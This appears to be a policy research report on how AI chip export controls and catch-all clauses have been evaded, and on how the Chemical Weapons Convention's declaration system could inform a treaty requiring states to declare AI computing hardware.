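| Licences for unlisted items | 112 | 49 |
| Unlisted per 1,000 individual licences | about 18 | about 4 |

States with the trigger granted about four times as many licences for unlisted items, relative to their other licensing, as states without it. This would be expected if exporters in those states have to apply in more situations. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the list of states dates from May 2026 and the licences from 2024, and Spain and Luxembourg gave no figure for unlisted items. The Czech Republic and Latvia also account for 70 of the 112 licences granted by states with the trigger. Without those two countries, the rate for these states falls from about 18 to about 7.

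The European Commission reports €3.2 billion of individual authorizations for "other/non-listed items", about twelve times the total above. This figure probably overstates how much trade the catch-all affects, because the difference seems to come from licences under national control lists, which are closed lists too. French and Spanish licences of this kind alone were worth €2.9 billion.

Refusals are harder to count. Member states reported 487 denials in 2024, but the Commission's total does not separate listed from unlisted items. Licensing data cannot show how many suspicious orders companies turned down without applying for a licence, or how many they filled without noticing anything wrong. The small number of licences therefore does not show whether the clause is effective.

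### Parts and packages

The Dual-Use List itself guards against evasion in the general notes that precede its entries. Under General Note 3, an otherwise uncontrolled product is controlled if it contains a controlled component that is its "principal element" and that someone could feasibly remove or use for another purpose. Governments decide whether a component is the principal element by weighing its quantity, its value, the technological know-how involved and any special circumstances.

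An exporter might sell a "foundry line" consisting of a listed induction furnace and some cheap conveyor belts. The furnace accounts for most of the value, and the buyer can unbolt it, so the line needs a licence. One listed robot in a complete car factory would not trigger this requirement. The buyer could remove the robot, but it is too small a part of the factory to be the principal element.

AI hardware often travels inside other products too. A server with eight listed accelerators would probably meet the test, since the accelerators are removable and make up most of its value. A declaration could avoid the test by covering every listed chip on a state's territory, loose or installed. But the state would then have to look for single chips inside medical scanners and factory equipment, so drafters might keep a version of the test to exclude such chips.

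General Note 4, which concerns the opposite method of shipping a controlled item as separate parts, is much weaker. Each government will "take such action as it can" to prevent this, and the group will keep looking for "a workable definition for component parts". The 2019 and 2023 editions contain the same sentence, so the group had apparently not found a definition by 2023.

The problem would be serious for chips, which go through several factories before they are ready to use. A state might hold thousands of finished processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and keep the memory and circuit boards in another building. If the list covered only complete accelerators, the state would not have to declare any of these parts. Drafters could close this gap by naming the stage of manufacture at which a die becomes declarable.

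### Uneven rules and ignorant sellers

Catch-all clauses leave a lot to national authorities, so a buyer refused in one country can try another. For listed dual-use items, the group's members have a strong defence against this. They notify one another when they refuse a transfer, and they consult the government that refused it before approving the same transfer. For refusals under the catch-all, paragraph 5 only encourages members to share information.

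In the EU, a state that uses Article 4(3) to require a licence for an unlisted item must, where appropriate, inform the Commission and the other member states. Officials have also tried to bring their practices closer. An earlier Commission report, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes how the coordination group for dual-use controls reviewed national catch-alls to find "commonalities". These efforts help governments learn of each other's decisions but have not produced a single rule, as the division over suspicion shows. Defenders of national discretion can reply that the group's members never agreed to joint licensing. Its 2026 history describes export decisions as each state's prerogative.

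Catch-all clauses place much of the burden on exporters. To find one suspicious order, a company may have to screen hundreds of innocent ones, and that work does not appear in the licensing figures. Nilsson conceded that catch-alls had at times burdened both industry and government, but thought the benefit to non-proliferation justified it. Guidance on red flags makes screening easier, and a notice can remove the need for a company to decide. These measures are most helpful to large exporters that sell to known buyers, while a small company with a new customer in an unfamiliar market still has to judge for itself.

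A more basic weakness is that the clause depends on information the buyer can hide. A front company with a plausible story gives the seller no reason for suspicion. The rules can also reward a seller for asking few questions, particularly in countries where only actual awareness triggers the clause. The American "reason to believe" standard and the European suspicion trigger reduce this incentive, because an exporter who ignores obvious warning signs may still be liable. Audits make the threat of liability more credible, and EU authorities carried out 1,353 of them in 2024.

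An informed notice offers another answer, since the government may know things that the seller does not. In the United States, the Defense, Energy and State Departments help review licence applications, often with the intelligence agencies. However, a notice depends on the quality of the government's information, and it may arrive after the first shipments have left. Informed notices are still probably the most useful part of the system for an AI agreement, because they let someone with better information correct the judgment of the party that owes the duty.

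### From a sale to an inventory

A catch-all clause in export control applies to one sale at a time. The seller has an order with a product, a buyer and a destination, and can ask a licensing officer about it before shipping. If the clause is too broad, the officer can still approve harmless sales.

A declaration has none of these supports. It covers all hardware within its scope on a state's territory, including hardware that arrived years ago and has not changed hands since. No order prompts the state to examine a particular building, so its officials have to search for the hardware themselves. The use can also change without any transaction, as when a company moves a cluster of unlisted chips from weather forecasting to training a language model. And the declaring state has no licensing officer above it to settle doubtful cases.

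A declaration clause that copied the phrase "may be intended" would cover nearly all accelerators, because almost any large group of them could be meant for training. The phrase is narrower in export control, since few of the world's vacuum pumps could plausibly be meant for a nuclear weapon. If the aim is to cover all accelerators, a list could do that more clearly.

An adapted clause might read as follows (the annex and the deadlines are invented):

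*Each Party shall declare all unlisted computing hardware on its territory that anyone uses to train AI models. A Party that has made the inquiries in Annex C does not breach this duty by an omission that it did not know of, if it corrects the omission within 30 days of learning of it. The verifier may notify a Party of hardware that appears to fall under this duty, and the Party shall within 60 days declare it or explain why it need not.*

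Under a catch-all clause, an exporter's knowledge determines whether it needs a licence. If a declaration duty worked the same way, a state would not have to declare a cluster it did not know about, and could shorten its declaration by avoiding information. The model clause therefore bases the duty on the actual use of the hardware, and the state's knowledge affects only whether an omission is a breach. Drafters would still have to decide whose knowledge counts as the state's. If only the knowledge of the office that prepares the declaration counts, a defense ministry could run a large cluster without telling that office. It would be safer to include every government agency. Including private operators as well would put more pressure on governments to regulate them, but it would also make a state answerable for companies that lied to it.

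**How hard the state must search.** An exporter mainly has to react to warning signs in the orders it receives, while a state would have to look for hardware that nobody has reported to it. The nuclear protocol's standard for certain private research is "every reasonable effort", which two governments could interpret very differently. A list of specific inquiries would be easier to apply. Annex C might require annual returns from all data centers above a certain power capacity, a check of import records, and written questions to cloud companies about their largest customers. The verifier could then check whether the state had made these inquiries, even if it could not yet tell whether the answers were true. But a state might do exactly what the annex required and ignore other evidence, so the model clause protects a state only if it did not know of the omission.

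In export control, a government issues catch-all notices to companies over which it has legal power. A declaring state cannot usefully notify itself, so the power would have to go to the verifier or to the other parties. Neither can command a sovereign state the way a licensing office commands an exporter, and few governments would let a foreign body decide conclusively what they must declare. A notice that required the state to declare or explain would be more realistic, and it would still have consequences because inspectors could test the explanation. Rivals might misuse the procedure to learn about each other's military computing, so the parties would probably want the verifier to review the evidence before it sent a notice.

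The verifier could also issue notices about products, much as export authorities do. If a manufacturer released a powerful chip just below the limit in the agreement's list, the verifier could notify all parties that they must declare it until the next review of the list. The notice would apply regardless of anyone's intentions, and it could take effect long before a committee agreed on an amendment. But it would also give the verifier some of the power to amend the agreement, and states may be more reluctant to accept that than a question about a single building.

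## How have AI chips escaped control lists, and what did catch-all rules add?

Since 2022 Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just outside the limits in US export rules, to keep selling to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, has responded by rewriting the list and, more recently, adding controls that depend on who uses the chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the stated aim since 2018 has been to restrict China's access to advanced chips, its ability to make them and its use of the computing they provide. Both the limits and the chips' specifications are public, so readers can trace how sellers reacted to each wording.

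### Two limits joined by "and"

In August 2022 the government sent Nvidia an informed notice that its A100 and H100 now needed licences for China. BIS added a similar requirement to the control list that October. The new entry covered a chip only if it had both fast arithmetic and a fast interconnect, the link through which it exchanges data with other chips. In a large training run, chips with slow links spend more time waiting for one another's results.

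Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower interconnect. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Both kept the original chips' speed at the arithmetic used for AI. The list covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to get below just one of them. It reduced interconnect speed because its customers could more easily do without it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s, arranging the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

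A second parameter can therefore make an entry either narrower or wider. If the two limits are joined by "and", a designer can avoid the entry by keeping the chip under whichever limit is easier to meet, whereas "or" requires staying under both. But "or" also covers more products that nobody is worried about, such as a network chip that moves data very quickly and does little arithmetic. The drafters of the 2022 entry kept such products out, but in doing so they also let the A800 and H800 through.

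### Performance density

BIS revised the entry in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by a trade law firm, explains that the new rules were meant to close loopholes in those of the year before, and that observers already expected further updates at least annually. BIS dropped the interconnect limit. In its place it used TPP and a second measure, performance density:

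performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters.

The A800 and H800 both exceed 4,800 TPP, so they now needed a licence regardless of interconnect speed. The rule also used performance density because a buyer could replace one fast chip with several slower ones.

A hypothetical chip with 6,000 TPP and an area of 800 square millimeters has a density of 7.5. If its designer cuts it in half, each of the two resulting chips has 3,000 TPP and an area of 400 square millimeters. Both are below the 4,800 TPP threshold, and a customer who wants the original performance can buy twice as many. But because performance and area have both halved, each chip's density is still 7.5, so a density limit of 5 (also hypothetical) would put both back on the list.

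The designer has two ways to respond, and one is to divide the chip further, into quarters. Each quarter has 1,500 TPP, and the density test in the US entry begins only at 1,600, so the entry does not cover it. That floor is there to keep the entry from covering a great many small, efficient chips. A customer who bought quarters would need four times as many chips as with the original, plus extra boards and connections, which makes this a poor way to build a large cluster.

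The other response is to lower the density by using more silicon than the performance requires. A chip with 3,000 TPP and the full 800 square millimeters has a density of 3.75 and is under both limits, but the manufacturer has paid for a full-sized chip and can sell only half its performance. A density limit therefore makes evasion expensive without preventing it, and manufacturers can tolerate the expense if their customers can't legally buy a better chip.

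Nvidia took the second route with the H20, a large chip with sharply reduced arithmetic speed, so both its TPP and its density were low. The H20 also fell outside the second paragraph of the US entry, which sets lower limits for weaker data center chips. Interconnect speed no longer counted, so Nvidia could make the interconnect fast again. The H20 also had more memory than the H100, and faster memory, and neither TPP nor density measures memory.

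Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. If the parameters fill 50 gigabytes and the chip reads 2,000 gigabytes per second, it can read the whole model 40 times a second. A single user then gets at most about 40 tokens per second, even if the chip's arithmetic units could handle many more. A chip with slower arithmetic and faster memory might serve that user better. The H20 was thus weak for training by the measure BIS had chosen, but it was good for running finished models, which that measure largely failed to capture.

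### Why a published number becomes a target

Under a limit of 4,800 TPP, a chip with 4,799 is worth almost as much to a buyer as one with 4,800, but only the second needs a licence on speed alone. The most profitable design for a restricted market is therefore usually just below the limit. Lowering the limit brings more ordinary products onto the list, but chipmakers still have the same incentive to design just below it.

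A government could keep designers from aiming just below a limit by leaving it vague or secret. Exporters would then not know their obligations, and making those clear is the main strength of a closed list. Designers also need clear limits to plan, because they settle a chip's specifications long before the first sale. But a clear limit also lets an honest company design right up to it.

Additional parameters help most when they measure something that buyers need and cannot easily replace. Slow interconnect was a weak barrier because engineers could partly work around it. A limit on memory speed would have covered the H20, although it might also have covered processors unrelated to AI. The most important property also changes as developers find new ways to train and run models, so whoever maintains the list has to keep asking what a buyer could do with a chip that passes every test in it.

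### The H20 notice and the H200 rule

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The notice also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its interconnect speed or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In effect, the notice restored the interconnect test that BIS had dropped eighteen months earlier.

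By then Nvidia had been selling the H20 for about a year, and the notice didn't affect the chips already in China. It also proved easy to reverse. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. A company can't tell from any published text when such a notice will arrive or how long it will last. A designer who knows that the H20's specifications are the limit can also build a chip slightly below them.

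Companies had many other changes to follow. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of new rules on advanced computing items, chipmaking equipment and AI from the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of the second Trump administration.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export the H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. The H200 is still a listed chip that needs a licence. It has the same processor design as the H100 with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also close to 15,840, more than three times the limit in the list.

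Whether to list a chip and whether to allow its export are separate decisions, though a closed list can seem to combine them. BIS can keep a chip on the list, so that it sees every application, while changing its mind about which exports to allow. The parties to an AI agreement could do the same by setting the limit for declaring a chip well below any limit on owning or using it. Reporting a chip is a much smaller burden on a state than giving it up, so a low limit for declarations should be easier to accept.

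### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy listed chips could rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014. A data center in a third country could therefore lawfully import listed chips and sell time on them to a company in China.

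According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS had not broadly regulated remote access as such, though in 2025 it issued a public warning about access to advanced computing. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed, dealt with this gap.

It was also unclear whether chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought chips without licences for as long as 18 months, and that officials disagreed over whether there had been a gap. One likely source of the confusion was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that BIS announced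 in May 2025 it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that parts of that rule had restated older guidance, and companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied.

### A listed item, an end use and a total

BIS addressed renting in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. (Under an executive order, "super intelligence" now replaces "artificial intelligence" in these texts.)

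The rule requires a licence to export listed chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the party doing so knows they are for a data center that will give certain companies access to a "significant" volume of computing, meaning more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

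The licence requirement thus joins a listed item, an end use and a total, and each part has its own effect.

The catch-all applies only to items already on the control list, so chips designed to fall below the list's thresholds still escape it, however many are used together. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers the chips in entry 3A090 (except separately listed high-bandwidth memory), the computers in a companion entry, and some related items. A data center could rent out 5,000 unlisted chips of 3,000 TPP each, or 15 million TPP in total, and the rule would not apply.

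BIS calls the rule an end-use control, but it depends mainly on who the customer is. That makes it easier for an operator to apply, since looking up a company's headquarters is simpler than finding out what the company is training. The rule covers data centers "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries. The only part that depends on what the chips are doing is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

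The total is about 758 H100-equivalents (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 757.6). At Scher and colleagues' estimated 2025 price, the chips would cost roughly $24 million. The limit is about 47 times the 16 H100-equivalents in their draft treaty. The limit applies to the computing that the restricted customers can use, so a very large data center can stay under it by renting them only a small part of its capacity.

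The table shows how the parts interact for a hypothetical operator in Norway that plans to import H100s and knows who its customers will be.

| Planned use of the H100s | TPP available to Chinese companies | Licence under this rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 rented to one Chinese company | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 rented to one Chinese company | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 500 at each of two linked sites, all rented to one Chinese company | 15.8 million | Yes |
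| 500 rented to each of two unrelated Chinese companies | 7.9 million each | Depends on whether the two are added together |
| 1,500 rented to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | 23.8 million | No |

The fourth case is uncertain because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Drafters who borrow this threshold for a declaration should specify which one they mean. In the third case, the two sites count as one because they are "linked", meaning networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster, although Morrison Foerster already advises companies with several sites to consider serving restricted customers separately from others.

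### When the customer changes

Unlike most catch-all clauses in export control, the November rule continues to apply after delivery. If a data center starts out with only Norwegian customers and later gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence at that point, even if they took no part in the original export. The chips also remain covered inside a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

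Data centers that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator therefore has to review its existing customers and keep track of changes in who they are and who owns them. This is probably the US chip rule closest to a declaration duty, because it depends on the current use of hardware that may have been in place for years.

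The rule also shows how much uncertainty such a duty can create for those who have to apply it. BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", while Wiley's lawyers conclude that US controls did not previously stop data centers from giving this kind of remote access. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. The rule is only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet on how well operators comply or how many customers get around it.

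BIS considers the risk of diversion too high to rely on the end-use test in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it now requires a licence for advanced chips sent there, whatever the exporter knows. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A test based on destination covers many innocent buyers, but customs officers can apply it by checking the address.

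### A presumption of control

Another weakness of parameter entries is that the people handling a chip may not know its parameters. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, knows a die's size and manufacturing process, but it largely relies on the designer to tell it the chip's performance and purpose. In 2024, analysts took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, even though US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei with such chips.

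In January 2025 a new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule created a presumption that certain logic chips made with advanced processes belong to the main paragraph of 3A090 and are designed or marketed for data centers. Foundries and the companies that package and test chips must treat these chips as controlled unless they can overcome the presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) summarized the three ways to do so in an April rule that postponed one of the deadlines. They involve a designer that BIS has approved, an approved packaging company, or an "authorized" designer that meets set criteria. Companies apply to a committee of officials for approval.

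Under an ordinary list entry, a dishonest designer has a reason to withhold information, because a foundry with no evidence of high performance may conclude that it needs no licence. Under a presumption, the chip stays controlled when information is missing. Honest designers of advanced chips for phones or cars then have to show that their products are harmless, a burden that the lists of approved companies are meant to reduce. These lists also make a new kind of evasion possible, since someone could order chips through a company that qualifies. The November 2026 rule made this harder by narrowing the options for designers located, or with their ultimate parent, in certain countries.

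A presumption could be very useful in a declaration. If inspectors found 3,000 unmarked processor boards in a warehouse, under an ordinary parameter entry they would have to prove that the chips exceeded the limit. Under a presumption, the state would have to declare the boards or provide test results showing that they fell below the limit, so the result would not depend on its goodwill. Governments might have legitimate reasons to object, for instance if the boards came from a weapon system whose performance was secret, so the parties would need a way to test a sample that revealed only whether the chips exceeded the limit.

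### Ways around an end-use clause

A buyer can avoid an end-use clause without the chip redesign needed to avoid a list, by controlling what other people know about the transaction. The simplest way is to keep the seller from learning the relevant fact. BIS expects data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their indirect ownership, and American law treats having reason to believe something as knowing it. But chips often pass from the manufacturer to a distributor, a server builder, a data center and a cloud reseller. Each may know only the next company in the chain and have little commercial reason to ask about the rest.

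A customer can also lie about the use. The exemption for recommender systems is vulnerable to this because the same accelerators can switch from running product recommendations to training a language model within a day. The operator can see how many chips a customer has rented and how busy they are, but customers have good reasons to keep their code and data private. A statement that was true when the customer signed it can also become false if the use changes months later.

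Intermediaries make both methods more effective. A company with headquarters in an unrestricted country can rent the computing and pass it on. The November rule covers this indirect access, but the exporter still has to know about it. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed for AI chips, some of which may have been sent to China. Companies can also avoid the headquarters test by relocating or by changing who formally owns them. BIS seems to doubt that pressure on companies will be enough, because it is threatening governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

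The American record probably makes lists look worse than end-use clauses, because evasion of a list tends to be public. Nvidia advertised the A800 and published its specifications, so BIS could see exactly how the chip had escaped the list entry and rewrite the entry within a year. Evasion of an end-use clause is usually secret, and an authority may never learn that the clause has failed.

### Sellers and declaring states

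Nvidia designed chips to fall below the export-control limits because a licence requirement could shut it out of a large market. A declaration does not by itself stop anyone from selling or using a chip. If a state only has to report its accelerators, a manufacturer gains little by making one slightly too slow to report. Manufacturers will probably design fewer chips to avoid a declaration duty than they have to avoid export controls.

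That changes if being declared has consequences. An agreement might send inspectors to declared sites or limit how the chips there can be used, and some operators would then pay extra for hardware that kept them off the list. A government that wanted to conceal a project would have a stronger motive. Because it would not need the chip to be profitable, it could accept the wasted silicon that makes a low-density design unattractive to a company. Few states could do this, since it would still require their own chip designers or a cooperative supplier, and probably several years.

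Many more could use chips that already exist. If negotiators copied the 4,800 TPP limit from the US rules, China would have to declare its A800s and H800s but could lawfully leave out every H20, because Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below that limit. Negotiators who borrow a limit from export controls should therefore check which chips companies designed to avoid it, and preferably set their own limit low enough to include those chips.

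End-use clauses carry over to declarations less well. When a data center operator hides a Chinese customer from BIS, it is deceiving a government that wants the truth and can use subpoenas, audits and penalties to get it. Under a declaration duty, the government that collects the facts may itself want to hide them. It could accept an operator's false statement without checking, or arrange for an intermediary to hold the lease.

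## How does the chemical weapons treaty combine lists with a catch-all declaration?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest existing example of a duty to declare that includes a catch-all. It entered into force in 1997, and its 193 member states report on their own chemical industries. It bans chemical weapons, which it defines by purpose, and names chemicals for monitoring in three schedules. It also requires states to declare sites that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on those schedules.

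### A ban based on purpose

Article II in the current text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines toxic chemicals and the chemicals used to make them as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

The types and quantities of chemicals must fit the owner's stated purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks could justify holding a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tons. Inspectors can therefore compare the owner's explanation with the chemicals themselves.

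The ban covers chemicals that the drafters never considered. In February 2026, five European governments announced that they had concluded the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that none of the schedules names. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the agency's head replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people. It makes no difference whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory.

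### The schedules

The three schedules are closed lists that the treaty uses only for verification. Leaving a chemical off the lists affects what states must report about it, but does not make it lawful as a weapon.

Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Industry uses the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 more widely, so states declare the plants that handle them only above set quantities. India's National Authority's *Declarations* lists the yearly limits for companies as 1 kilogram to 1 tonne for Schedule 2, depending on the chemical, and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. Some entries in the schedules name one substance. Others, which India's National Authority describes as generic, cover a family of molecules with a common structure, so they work much like parameter entries.

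Member states first amended the schedules in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013). The change took effect in June 2020. The additions included the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned several people in the English towns of Salisbury and Amesbury in 2018. The ban covered that agent even before it was listed, and the OPCW's head refers to both incidents as chemical weapons use.

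The amendment did change what states must declare. Before it, a laboratory that made a small amount of a Novichok agent to test protective equipment did not have to report it under Schedule 1. The outdated list therefore left the verifier with less information, but the weapon was still illegal. US chip controls had no similar general ban to cover the H20 when it fell outside their list.

### Plants that make unlisted chemicals

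Part IX of the treaty's verification annex contains the catch-all. As the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets it out, a state must list every plant site that in the previous calendar year did either of the following:

- synthesized more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in total
- had at least one plant that synthesized more than 30 tonnes of an unscheduled discrete organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

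"Unscheduled" means that the chemical is on none of the three schedules. A discrete organic chemical is any identifiable compound of carbon other than its oxides, its sulfides and metal carbonates. In 1997 the member states also excluded polymers, such as plastics, and compounds containing only carbon and a metal. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. The limit is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because these elements are found in known weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard agent contains sulfur.

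The 200-tonne limit is an aggregate threshold that applies to a site's combined output, while the 30-tonne limit applies to a single chemical in a single plant. Neither limit depends on the product's intended use.

Suppose a site makes 150 tonnes of acetone and 60 tonnes of methyl acrylate. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), which explain the rule to British companies, list both as examples of declarable chemicals. The state must declare the site because the total is 210 tonnes, even though neither chemical reaches the 200-tonne threshold on its own.

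A second site makes 25 tonnes of triphenylphosphine, which contains phosphorus, and 25 tonnes of sodium thiocyanate, which contains sulfur. The state does not have to declare the site, because its total is 50 tonnes and neither chemical exceeds 30 tonnes. If production of triphenylphosphine rose to 31 tonnes the next year, the state would have to declare the site.

Other invented cases show where the edges of the rule lie.

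| Site's output last year | Declare? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tonnes of ethanol, synthesized from ethene | Yes | Above 200 tonnes |
| 5,000 tonnes of ethanol, fermented | No | British guidance excludes biological production |
| 500 tonnes of toluene | No | The site makes only hydrocarbons |
| 500 tonnes of toluene and 1 tonne of acetone | Yes | The site loses its exemption, so all 501 tonnes count |
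| 300 tonnes of pesticide, mixed from purchased ingredients | No | Mixing is not synthesis |

The layout of a site can also affect how much of its production counts. If one plant makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate chemical and another plant on the site turns it into 110 tonnes of a final product, the total is 230 tonnes. If a single plant carries out both steps, only the 110 tonnes of final product count. A company could therefore take a site off the list by combining two plants, without changing the chemistry.

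Governments can interpret even a measurable rule differently. The British guidance gives a 5 percent concentration limit for mixtures, while the OPCW's handbook notes that the treaty has no low-concentration exemption for unscheduled chemicals. In 2024, member states were still discussing how to treat biological production processes.

The declaration is short. It gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants, and a broad range for the amount produced, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The state doesn't have to name the chemicals, which protects trade secrets but means the verifier knows little about each site.

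### How many sites states declare

The catch-all accounts for most of the sites that states declare. The figures from the OPCW (2025) are for the end of 2024.

| Category | Declared sites | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
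| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

About 84 percent of the declared sites are there because of unlisted chemicals. A closed list would have missed almost all of them.

The proportion is even higher in India. Its National Authority counted 680 declared facilities for 2023, of which 602 made unlisted chemicals, 40 came under Schedule 3, 36 under Schedule 2 and two under Schedule 1. The total for 2007 was 415, and unlisted chemicals account for 242 of the 265 facilities added since then. Some of this growth probably comes from new factories, but some may come from officials getting better at finding old ones, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

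In Britain, by contrast, the number of organizations declaring unlisted organic chemicals fell from 132 in 1997 to 66 in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In both countries the declarations changed while the rule stayed the same, because a quantity limit needs no amendment when companies develop new products.

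Many governments file late. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 76 states met the deadline for their 2024 declarations and another 25 filed within the following year. For 2025, 72 states filed on time.

### Mistakes in declarations

Officials and plant managers often misread the rule. The OPCW's handbook describes several common errors, most of which lead a state to declare too much. Some companies report pesticides or medicines that they only mix from purchased ingredients. Others count polymers, or treat sulfuric acid as a declarable sulfur compound although it contains no carbon.

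Some errors can instead lead a state to omit a site it must declare. Officials sometimes think that chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine form a separate class and leave them out of the 200-tonne total. A site that made 180 tonnes of other organic chemicals and 25 tonnes of a fluorine compound has made 205 tonnes, so the state must declare it. An official who excludes the fluorine compound would count only 180 tonnes and leave the site out.

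Omissions from annual updates also caused confusion. Some governments left out a closed plant, assuming that this removed it from the list, while the agency took the lack of an update to mean that nothing had changed. The OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008) attributes about half of all unnecessary inspections of these sites to misread rules and about 40 percent to late updates. That year the agency recommended that states replace their whole list annually. They now do so for about 99 percent of the sites, and only three inspections in 2024 were found to be at sites not open to inspection.

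These figures probably understate how often states leave sites out, because inspectors discover most errors by visiting declared sites. Those visits can show that a plant did not belong on the list, but inspectors have no similar occasion to visit a plant that a government forgot to declare.

### Do harmless plants waste inspectors' time?

Nearly all the sites that the catch-all covers make ordinary products, so critics can object that it gives inspectors too many harmless plants to check. In 2024 these sites accounted for 137 of the 200 industry inspections and about half of the inspectors' working days. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainty", the agency's term for an unresolved doubt about compliance, in any of the 200 inspections, although 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Inspectors also recommended fuller declarations in 108 cases.

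Defenders of the rule can reply that a government could convert such a plant to make weapons. A clean record shows what the plants were making when inspectors came, but reveals little about what they could make. The agency's own definitions allow for plants that make different scheduled chemicals on the same process line at different times. Conversion has also been possible in the other direction, since 23 of the 97 former chemical weapons factories that states declared now serve permitted purposes.

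The reply is a good reason to declare these plants, but a weaker reason to inspect them all equally. A declaration takes little work, because a company mainly reports an address and a production range. An inspection takes a team up to 24 hours on site, plus travel. The treaty therefore combines broad declarations with few visits. The agency picks sites at random, weighted by geography and what it knows about each site, and gives the state at least 120 hours' notice. Inspectors check that the declaration matches the site and, in particular, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

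The treaty caps the number of these visits a country can receive each year at sites that make unlisted or Schedule 3 chemicals. The cap is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites of these kinds, or 20, whichever is lower. India had 642 such sites in 2023, so the formula gives 35 and the cap of 20 applies. At that rate, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit every site once.

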